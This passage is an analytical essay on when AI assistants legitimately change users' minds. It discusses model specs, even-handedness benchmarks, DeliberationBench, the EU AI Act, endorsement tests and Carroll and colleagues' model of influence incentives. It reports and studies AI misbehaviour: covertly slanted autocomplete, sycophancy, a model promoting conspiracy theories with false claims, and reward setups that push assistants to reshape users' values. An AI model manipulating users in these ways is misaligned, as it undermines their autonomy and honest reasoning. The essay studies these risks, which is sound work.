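*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the Model Spec from 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Read literally, this cautious rule would discourage a model from talking someone out of a false conspiracy theory. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a different principle in the February 2025 version, "Seek the truth together", which says models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda.

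According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the 2025 rules also prohibit steering users through selective emphasis. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models may change many of the defaults, but they may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly commits not to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That would rule out the kind of hidden instruction researchers used to slant their chatbots.

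The company revised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier update, in August, that clarified how models should respond when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise. This matters for correction because the congestion-charge user might ask a question with such a premise, for example why the city wants to charge its poorest drivers.

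Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is more explicit about which methods of influence are acceptable. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements (paltering) or selective emphasis. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign of manipulation.

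Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy", meaning their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person nudging her friends. Claude may still share its views and call false claims false. Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers as a kind of cowardice.

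These rules fit open conversation better than co-writing. Anthropic's honesty standards cover what Claude sincerely asserts, which doesn't include a persuasive essay that a user asks for. A suggested ending for the user's own sentence is arguably not Claude's assertion either. Slanted autocomplete would still conflict with the rule against hidden agendas and with the protection of autonomy, but the ban on lying would hardly apply to it.

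Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when researchers asked it to, often with false claims.

Both companies also test their models for political even-handedness, and each published its method in autumn 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to neutral to conservative. Another model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic gave its models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A model compared the two answers for quality and effort, and checked whether each acknowledged opposing arguments and whether either was a refusal.

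A test with paired requests can detect an assistant that writes a strong case for the congestion charge and a weak one against it. But an assistant can treat both sides alike without following the evidence. If it wrote equally good essays arguing that chemtrails are real and that they aren't, it would pass the paired test, although one essay would mislead its readers. Both tests also examine only the answers, not their effect on readers. Even the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment shifted opinions, which nobody could have measured from its answers alone.

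### The legal line

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since 2 February 2025. Like the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, it covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information and leaves them free to decide. The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than the philosophers' tests. A writing assistant that secretly slanted a few thousand letters about a congestion charge would fail most of those tests but might well be legal.

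## Judging a change against informed public deliberation

A company could decide how a good thinking partner should affect its users' views by looking at how people change their minds under conditions most of us would call fair. Suppose residents usually come to like the congestion charge more after they read balanced material about it, question experts and talk to people who disagree with them. It would be reassuring if the assistant's users also came to like it more, but if they came to like it less, the company should find out why.

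*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turned this idea into a benchmark, a standard test repeatable on different AI models. It compared the effect of conversations with six models to that of deliberative polls on the same policies.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these polls, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered US voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave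 the best arguments for and against each proposal. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

At the end, everyone filled in the same questionnaire in private. The organisers did not ask the groups to reach a consensus, so people had less reason to go along with the others. A control group of 844 voters answered the questions at about the same times without the briefing or the discussions.

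Democrats and Republicans had been sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend they had moved closer together on 20 of them, while the control group had hardly changed, according to Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* On average, participants moved to the left on immigration, the environment, health and foreign policy, and to the right on the economy.

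The discussion seems to matter as well as the briefing. Fishkin and Siu's team notes that in polls that separated the two, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. A conversation with a chatbot falls between briefing and discussion, because it can answer a user's own doubts but doesn't bring her face to face with anyone who would lose from the policy.

### What DeliberationBench found

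Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics were political, such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and the rest were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans. Each rated the proposals on one topic, had a text conversation with a randomly chosen model, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic, and the researchers encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The only standing instruction was to keep the model's name and maker secret, so that people's opinions of the company would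 not affect the result.

The remaining quarter, the control group, chatted about travel. Having a control group was especially important for the topics about chatbots, since talking to a chatbot about anything might change someone's opinion of how chatbots should behave.

Conversations about the policies lasted ten minutes on average. Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting changes in either direction. Some of that change is probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

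For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls tended to gain more in the chats too. If the two were unrelated, an association at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The association also held within groups defined by party or by people's initial views. Individual proposals could still have moved differently in the two settings.

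The travel chats showed no detectable association with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the policies, rather than merely talking to a chatbot, produced the match. This is likely, but the control group was a third the size of the group that discussed the policies, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there.

### Shared evidence or shared slant

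The six models had very similar effects. They differed by more than chance would usually produce on only one of the 12 topics, American emissions targets (p = 0.01), and with 12 topics there is about an 11% chance of at least one result like that even if the models' effects were identical. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, but this made little difference to how their opinions moved.

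Hewitt and colleagues think the similarity may ease fears that any one of these models has a distinctive political influence. But the models might agree because they all draw on the same good evidence, or because they share a political slant. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the political biases of different models were highly correlated. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average.

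Such a lean can affect people even when nobody has asked the model to persuade them. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The researchers then asked for their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

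Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. This difference was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, but it was about half as large as the effect of summaries that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal framing. We can't tell from the experiment which source was slanted, since Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise.

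A spoken conversation produced a similar result. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked to GPT-4o about it for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their views without talking to a model. Opinions moved towards whichever side the researchers gave GPT-4o to maintain, and moved further when that side was pro-feminist. They also moved in a pro-feminist direction when GPT-4o had no assigned side. Frantzi and colleagues think this reflects a lean in the model. Participants might also have learned facts about women's pay or safety, and their opinions alone can't show which explanation is right.

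DeliberationBench can distinguish the two explanations, because deliberation does not always move people to the left. In Dallas, Democrats' support for the most ambitious redistribution plans fell sharply. The benchmark includes plans of this kind, such as a government grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. A model that simply leaned left would tend to raise support for them, while one that gave people the considerations participants heard in Dallas would tend to lower it. The match with the polls is more reassuring if it holds on proposals like these than if it comes mostly from popular ones such as solar power.

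### Why opinions did not move closer together

In the original polls, people's opinions became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. The rise was statistically significant, but not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so it may have had little to do with what the models said about the policies. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the chats.

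Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference, but they did not test this. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in nearly all the conversations they studied but no link between it and changes of opinion. However, a link would have been hard to detect with so few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

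*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers randomly varied both the slant of an AI's information about ranked-choice voting (a DeliberationBench topic) and how sycophantic its tone was. The slant strongly affected opinions, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect.

Another, simpler explanation is that members of a deliberative group spend a weekend hearing the same arguments, often from people they have come to know, while each chatbot user has a separate conversation in which her own questions determine much of what she hears. A user who worries about lower-income drivers and one who worries about asthma could both receive accurate answers and end up with views that are further apart.

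### Average changes and individual users

Hewitt and colleagues call DeliberationBench a procedural benchmark because its standard comes from a fair process and people need not agree in advance on which way opinion should shift. But only the polls are known to have followed that process. For the assistants, the benchmark measures which way users' opinions shifted, not how the shift came about.

Four residents show how much an average can hide. They rate the congestion charge 2, 4, 6 and 8, which averages 5.

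| | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C | Resident D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After a deliberative poll | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| After talking to an assistant | 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The poll and the assistant both raised the average by one point. But the poll mostly changed the mind of resident A, who had opposed the charge, while the assistant mostly made resident C more enthusiastic. The assistant also left the residents further apart than they started.

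In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how far deliberation reshuffles people's positions relative to one another, which the average and the spread both leave out. They applied their measure to two large online polls, including the 2023 forum from which DeliberationBench takes its chatbot topics. Even this measure would not show whether a particular user was right to change her mind. That would require knowing what she would have thought after deliberating, and nobody in the chatbot experiment had also attended a poll.

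The benchmark also doesn't distinguish a change of beliefs from a change of values. If residents at a poll learned about the exemptions while the assistant's users came to care less about poorer drivers, support could rise equally in both groups, and the result would still count as a match.

More detailed polling could help. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* uses discussions of American fiscal policy to present a method for separating shifts in people's general left–right outlook from shifts on a specific topic. Even if an assistant and deliberation raised support for a tax equally, deliberation might change only people's view of that tax while the assistant changed their general outlook. That would suggest the assistant was reshaping their values.

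### Whether deliberation has a slant of its own

Critics on both sides have suspected that organised deliberation is a way of getting people to agree with the organisers. The legal scholar Richard Posner called it "a power grab by the articulate class", and the economist Dean Baker dismissed a series of public forums on the American budget as propaganda. Organisers do choose which experts to invite and what to put in the briefing.

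In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for a pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier deliberative polls had significantly changed their minds. They found no overall movement to the left or right, but a weak tendency towards cosmopolitan views, which favour cooperation across borders, and weaker signs of a shift towards egalitarian and collectivist ones. The cosmopolitan and collectivist shifts were strongest on statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs. The sample was small and excluded statements on which opinion had not changed significantly.

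A tendency like this is not necessarily a bias, since people who spend a weekend listening to strangers may have good reason to think more about others. But someone who puts their own country first might reasonably object to using the result as a standard. And if assistants lean the same way as the polls do, their answers will match the benchmark, and the comparison won't reveal the slant.

Group pressure seems to be a smaller problem. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. Groups did not routinely become uniform or more extreme, or adopt the views of their socially advantaged members.

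The changes also fade. Ten months after the weekend in Dallas, only 0.34 points of the 1.17-point shift on immigration remained, and almost none of the shift on the economy. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reply that a poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that participants went home to their usual news and friends during a bitter election campaign. That is a good defence of using the polls to advise a government, but it helps less in deciding which of a user's views her assistant should treat as the considered one, because she also returns to her usual news and friends after talking to the assistant.

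### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists including Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens have used surveys, rather than group deliberation, to study how better information would change public opinion. Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* describes the usual survey, which tests people's knowledge with questions such as how many senators each state has, asks about their policy preferences, and records their backgrounds. Researchers then estimate how opinions differ between more and less knowledgeable people of similar backgrounds, and predict what everyone would think if they all knew as much as the best informed.

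Suppose that among renters of the same age, income and party, 30% of those who know little about politics support the congestion charge, compared with 50% of those who know a lot. The method predicts that about half of all such renters would support it if they were well informed.

The prediction assumes that knowledge explains the difference. But people who follow politics closely may also care about different things from people who don't, and a survey that records only age, income and party will miss this. An assistant that used the prediction as a target could then move users towards the values of people who follow politics closely. Knowing how many senators there are is also weak evidence that someone knows who would pay a congestion charge.

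Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* recounts that the political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced by Althaus's estimates. One of his objections was that the simulated informed public was more favourable to free markets and more opposed to government services than the real public, but also more supportive of taxation.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the survey method with deliberative polling on the same respondents. Both indicated that political awareness has a strong effect across a range of policy areas. The survey method is much cheaper and avoids the influence of organisers and small groups, but a deliberative poll lets researchers observe people as they actually change their minds.

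Both fall short of the ideal behind them. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who included in perfect information what people would know after living with the results of each choice. No briefing can tell residents what ten years with a congestion charge would be like. (Whether an assistant should aim at informed preferences at all is a separate question.)

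### Why the researchers reject it as a training target

Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to score well on DeliberationBench, because training would penalise an assistant that improved on the polls, for instance by giving users important information that the briefing left out. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, their article about the benchmark, they add that another random sample of the public might have changed its mind somewhat differently. They therefore don't regard a perfect correlation with the polls as the ideal, though they would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning.

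They also acknowledge that a model could move people's views in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Training would make this worse by giving the model an incentive to influence users. The poll results are public, so a model could learn which views users are supposed to reach and use whatever arguments get them there.

Instead, they suggest running the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with accurate beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. When a model and a poll disagree, someone should examine the conversations, especially if the difference benefits the model's maker. For the congestion charge, that would mean reading what the assistant told people about who pays.

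Keeping the benchmark current will be difficult. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out immigration, among other issues, because the facts had changed since the last poll, and all their data come from the United States. They also can't run an experiment with thousands of people for every new model, so they plan to develop simulated users and test real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against experimental data first, which is essential because the language models that Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how far a conversation had moved an individual. Predicting the average change across thousands of users may be easier, since errors about individuals can cancel out, but they won't if the simulated users share the slant of the model they are meant to test.

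## Judging a change by whether the user approves of it

A poll can show what informed residents tend to think, but the congestion-charge user may feel that she is the best judge of her own change of mind. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as when a canteen puts the fruit where customers see it first.

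Under an endorsement test, an influence is acceptable if the person influenced approves of it. The test seems well suited to an assistant, which can ask the user whether she approves, but the conversation may have changed the values she uses to answer.

### When people's own judgement gives an answer

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides nudges by what people wanted beforehand. Often they already had a clear goal, which the nudge helps them reach. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose weight, and new calorie labels show her which dishes would help. Correcting the user's belief about who pays the congestion charge helps her in the same way, because she already cared about poorer drivers.

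Other people have a goal but struggle to act on it. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to quit. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, has a similar problem.

The economist Robert Sugden accepts the standard for cases like Ted's but doubts that they are common. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question itself nudged them, because it opened with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count the people who choose to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

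The standard works poorly when people had no clear preference, or when the nudge changes the one they had. Suppose Mary's insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the insurer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one. Thomas has to decide whether to have a risky operation. He will follow his doctor's advice whether it is for or against, because the doctor stresses how much he could lose by ignoring it. Both will think they are better off whichever way someone steers them, so their approval can't show which way to steer them.

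The second history of the congestion charge, in which the assistant kept bringing up clean air, may be a case like this. If the assistant had kept bringing up low-paid drivers instead, the user might have sent the city a letter against the charge and been just as content.

Sunstein thinks the standard still rules some nudges out. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the canteen and Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, dislikes her salad, the nudge has failed. But he admits that it isn't entirely comforting when a nudge passes because it changed what people like, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. Since approval can't decide between nudges that people would welcome equally, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

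### Whether there is a settled judgement to consult

Sugden argues that a person may not have a single judgement even after the nudge. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation while thinking about the benefits his doctor described. Shortly before the operation, he reads a medical website that dwells on the risks, and he wishes he had refused. In Sugden's view, Thomas's preference depended on the context all along, and the doctor chose the context rather than replacing an old preference with a new one. Anyone who wants to follow Thomas's own judgement must first decide which context counts.

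One answer is to appeal to latent preferences, those a person would reveal with full information and no errors of reasoning. Sugden argues that psychology gives us no good reason to believe in them. In Sunstein's example, Gretchen has no bias, yet what she eats still depends on what the canteen displays most prominently. Since she makes no errors, correcting them can't uncover a fixed preference.

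In a later reply, Sunstein writes that he has never used the term "latent preferences" and has no idea what it means. But he holds that people often have earlier preferences that bias or lack of information stops them from satisfying, and Sugden thinks this amounts to the same idea. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique powerful and asks whether economists can still measure welfare without overruling people's own judgements.

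The critique also creates a problem for informed preferences, which rely on a person's present value weights. If those weights depend on what she has just been discussing, she may have several sets of informed preferences. An assistant that asks for her approval at the end of a conversation does so in a context it has just created. It could ask again a week later, after she has talked to other people, but this would detect only influence that had worn off by then.

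### How an influence can produce its own approval

The most lasting changes come from what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people who have one learn what something is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and their core preferences and goals change. Becoming a parent is the standard example.

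Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that Thaler and Sunstein's standard gives no unique answer for choices of this kind, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, although it is a serious question whether anyone can compare two such different lives.

Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) describes a more troubling case. A man who is firmly against adopting a child gives in after his government subjects him to subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. Over the following months he comes to love the child. When the government reveals its methods, he says he is glad it used them, because he would never have adopted otherwise. His approval means the campaign passes the test, even though it would have appalled him at the start.

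In the congestion charge example, the user expects the charge to improve the air by 2 points and to make things worse for poorer drivers by 2. Suppose the assistant pressures her into sending a letter supporting the charge, and the pressure also shifts her value weights. She then judges the letter by her new weights.

| Shift in her weights | Weight on clean air | Weight on poorer drivers | Total for the charge | Her verdict on the letter |
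|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | −4 | Regrets it |
| Slight | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2 | Regrets it |
| Moderate | 4.5 | 4 | +1 | Approves |
| Thorough | 6 | 2 | +8 | Strongly approves |

A test based on her approval afterwards would condemn the slight shift and accept the thorough one, although the thorough one interfered with her values far more. (The ratings that users give assistants' answers can have the same weakness.)

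Asking the user whether she likes having her new values might help, but Pettigrew points out that preferences about which values to have often change along with the values themselves. A man without children may prefer to be someone who puts his friends first, and after adopting he may prefer to be someone who puts his child first.

A user could also approve of the result and condemn the method. A father can love his adopted child and still think the government had no right to blackmail him, so an influence doesn't always make people approve of it. A thorough enough influence could also change how much he minds the blackmail, but many won't go that far. Disapproval is therefore better evidence than approval. If a user regrets a change despite being pushed to welcome it, something has probably gone wrong.

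### Adding up the judgements of different selves

An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. This would block the government's campaign, because the man opposed adoption at the start. But in a blog post, *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew describes a case that defeats this version as well. It concerns someone who slightly prefers being a parent to staying child-free, but who would value both lives much less after becoming a parent. These numbers fit his description:

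| | Value of being a parent | Value of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 | 8 |
| Later, if she becomes a parent | 3 | 1 |
| Later, if she stays child-free | 9 | 8 |

She would welcome a nudge towards parenthood now, because she values being a parent at 9 and being childless at 8. She would still welcome it as a parent, when she would value those lives at 3 and 1. Yet the nudge leaves her with a life she values at 3 instead of one she would have valued at 8. Asking which life she prefers at each time misses this, because it never compares how much she values her life after the nudge with how much she would have valued her life without it.

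Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a way to make that comparison. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much that self values it. The group's utility for an outcome is a weighted average:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the selves who exist if that outcome occurs. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the person isn't sure what will happen, she multiplies the group's utility for each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, then adds the results.

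Pettigrew averages utilities but not beliefs. All of a person's selves want the truth about the same world, so none of them can complain if she relies on her present beliefs, updated on all her evidence. They share no such goal for their utilities, so a future self could complain if only her present utilities counted.

Suppose the woman deciding about parenthood gives equal weight to her present and later selves and none to her past self. Becoming a parent scores (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6, and staying child-free scores (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8. The nudge fails under this weighting, even though she would have approved of it at both times.

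The same method can also favour a change that the present self opposes. In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more, and would then value that job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same. Give her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest:

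- police: 3α + 10(1 − α)
- conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

The police job comes out ahead if α is less than 5/7. With equal weights it wins by 6.5 to 5.

Anyone judging an influence can use the same calculation. Suppose that having no congestion charge has a utility of 0 for every self. After the moderate shift, the charge's average utility is (−4 + 1) ÷ 2 = −1.5, so the influence fails even though the user now approves of it. After the thorough shift, the average is (−4 + 8) ÷ 2 = +2, so the influence passes. An assistant can therefore still pass with equal weights if it changes its user enough.

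The result therefore depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting them, but he suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present values. In his example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to want the money for his children once he retires. The more strongly the retired Fernando would object, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, so the less his objection counts. If the thoroughly changed user gets a weight of a quarter, the average falls to 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 8 = −1, and the influence fails the test.

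The same discount counts against someone who has changed just as much for good reasons, perhaps after years of friendship with a bus driver. The calculation also doesn't account for how the change came about, so a manipulation with good enough results would pass. The calculation is more useful for checking the results of an influence than as a complete test of whether the influence was legitimate.

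### Whether two selves share a scale

Averaging makes sense only if the numbers share a scale. A utility function records which options a person prefers and by how much, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has argued that nobody can compare the scales of one person's different selves. If so, we could multiply all the future police officer's utilities by 0.6 and describe her equally well. Her 10 would become a 6 and the police job would average 4.5, so Aneri should choose conservation.

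Pettigrew rejects several easy answers to the objection. One is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But then a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise his utility for a lemon ice cream, because he would lower the bottom of his scale. Another is to find two outcomes that Aneri values equally before and after the change. Joining the police shouldn't affect her taste for ice cream, but a complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she will value every complete outcome differently once she cares more about conformity.

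In his own answer, the matching intervals solution, Aneri compares differences in value. One possible outcome is that she is a police officer and eats chocolate ice cream. She might judge that its value to her has risen by exactly as much as her earlier self would have gained, as a police officer, from having chocolate instead of vanilla. If that gain was one point on her earlier scale, the outcome's value has risen by one point. Two such comparisons, for different outcomes, fix both the zero and the unit of her later scale.

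Pettigrew considers it reasonable to ask people to make this comparison, and it may be when they change careers. The comparison is harder to rely on after someone has been influenced, because she has to remember how strongly she used to feel. Jakesch and colleagues found that a slanted writing assistant also shifted what people said they used to think. A user whose memory had shifted in that way would underestimate how much the assistant had changed her. A record of her values from before the conversation would help, but it couldn't include comparisons with her later self, who didn't yet exist.

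### Asking for permission in advance

Approval given before the conversation can't be a product of it. The user could tell her assistant at the outset, "If I'm wrong about who pays, tell me, whichever way the figures point." She can say this without knowing which of her beliefs is false, as long as she accepts a standard, in this case the city's figures, that will still apply after she changes her mind. Because her permission covers evidence on either side, the assistant can't use it as an excuse to campaign for the charge.

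Values have no such standard. If she said, "Change how much I care about poorer drivers, whichever way is right," the assistant would have nothing like the city's figures to go by and would have to rely on its own values or its developer's. She can still approve a change that she describes herself. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who strikes the balance he wants. Giang knows roughly how his values would change, unlike a user who agrees to let an assistant "broaden her outlook."

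Even whether users permit an assistant to correct their beliefs can depend on how it asks. If an app has a "challenge my mistakes" setting that is on by default, many people will leave it on, and many would leave it off if it were off by default. They would be in Mary's position with her health plan. Their permission is more meaningful if they have to actively choose a setting.

Some people will refuse to be corrected. A man who believes in chemtrails, for example, may tell his assistant never to argue with him about them because he thinks scientists are part of the plot. His refusal then rests on the same belief the assistant would be correcting. Asking what he would permit if he were better informed assumes the correction he has refused. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant not to raise the subject, but to answer truthfully if he asks what the trails are made of, since declining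 a debate doesn't entitle him to false answers.

Requiring advance approval also rules out some kinds of growth. The man who doesn't want to adopt does not approve of the preferences he would have as a father, and Pettigrew notes that many people who go through transformative experiences would fail such a test. More information wouldn't necessarily help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit. Being told that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what it is like to eat or whether you will enjoy it. Nor can you learn what being a parent will be like for you by hearing about other people's children.

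One response is to leave people to find out for themselves. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has proposed a "right to revelatory autonomy", under which others may interfere in someone's transformative choices only when something outweighs that right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) disputes every part of this account, including the claim that it handles what people can't know beforehand better than rival accounts do. Even if the right exists, it would mostly require an assistant not to push people toward a choice, and a user who asks for help deciding whether to adopt would still need an answer.

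### Whether she would have resisted

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. Roughly, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Christman also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

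This test handles both adoption cases. The man whose government blackmailed him would have resisted if he had noticed the campaign at the time, so his change fails, however glad he is later. Someone who adopts freely and notices over many evenings that he would rather read to his daughter than see his friends may feel no urge to resist. His change passes, although he couldn't have approved of it beforehand.

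Accurate debunking seems to pass too, since it still works on people who know its aim, and anyone who objects to being persuaded can stop listening. Slanted autocomplete is harder to judge because no one asked users whether they would have wanted to stop its effect, which is Christman's question. The failed warnings show only that paying attention didn't stop it.

The result of this test depends on when the user examines the change. Suppose an assistant slightly shifts how much weight she gives her values in each of fifty conversations. By the thirtieth, she would be judging the process with values that the first twenty-nine had changed, and she might see nothing to resist. Showing her the whole path at the start would prevent this, but a man shown in advance how fatherhood would change his values might resist a change he would have been right to accept. Checking earlier protects better against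 manipulation but also blocks more growth.

A developer can't observe what a user would have resisted, but it can sometimes find out by telling her how the assistant tends to shift people's views. For example, the developer of the neutral "thinking partner" that shifted people towards success and status could warn users about this before they begin. Someone who already worries too much about her career might then close the program, while someone who always puts her own interests last might carry on and be glad of the push.

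## Which preferences an influencing assistant should serve

The user whose assistant changed her mind about the congestion charge still wants it to write her reply to the city's consultation. The assistant needs a rule about which of her preferences to follow, whether or not it changed her mind properly.

Carroll and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare eight rules for choosing which preferences an assistant should serve. They found that each rule either rewards the assistant for influence people would object to or risks leaving it unable to do much.

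### A model of a user who can change

Standard models of decision-making systems include a reward function, which scores everything that happens. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. When developers train an assistant this way, the reward function represents what the user wants and never changes.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the user also has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything about her that affects how she judges the assistant's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant can move her from one state to another. She can therefore give the same action a low score in her current state and a high score in a later one.

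Carroll and colleagues say that a rule creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes the user's reward function develop differently than it would without an assistant. This definition deliberately includes side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the rule would count as creating an influence incentive even though it never mentions users.

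In the paper's main example, an assistant can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob scores the content at −100 and would want the assistant to withhold it even if he became a believer. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100 and would want to keep seeing it even if he stopped believing.

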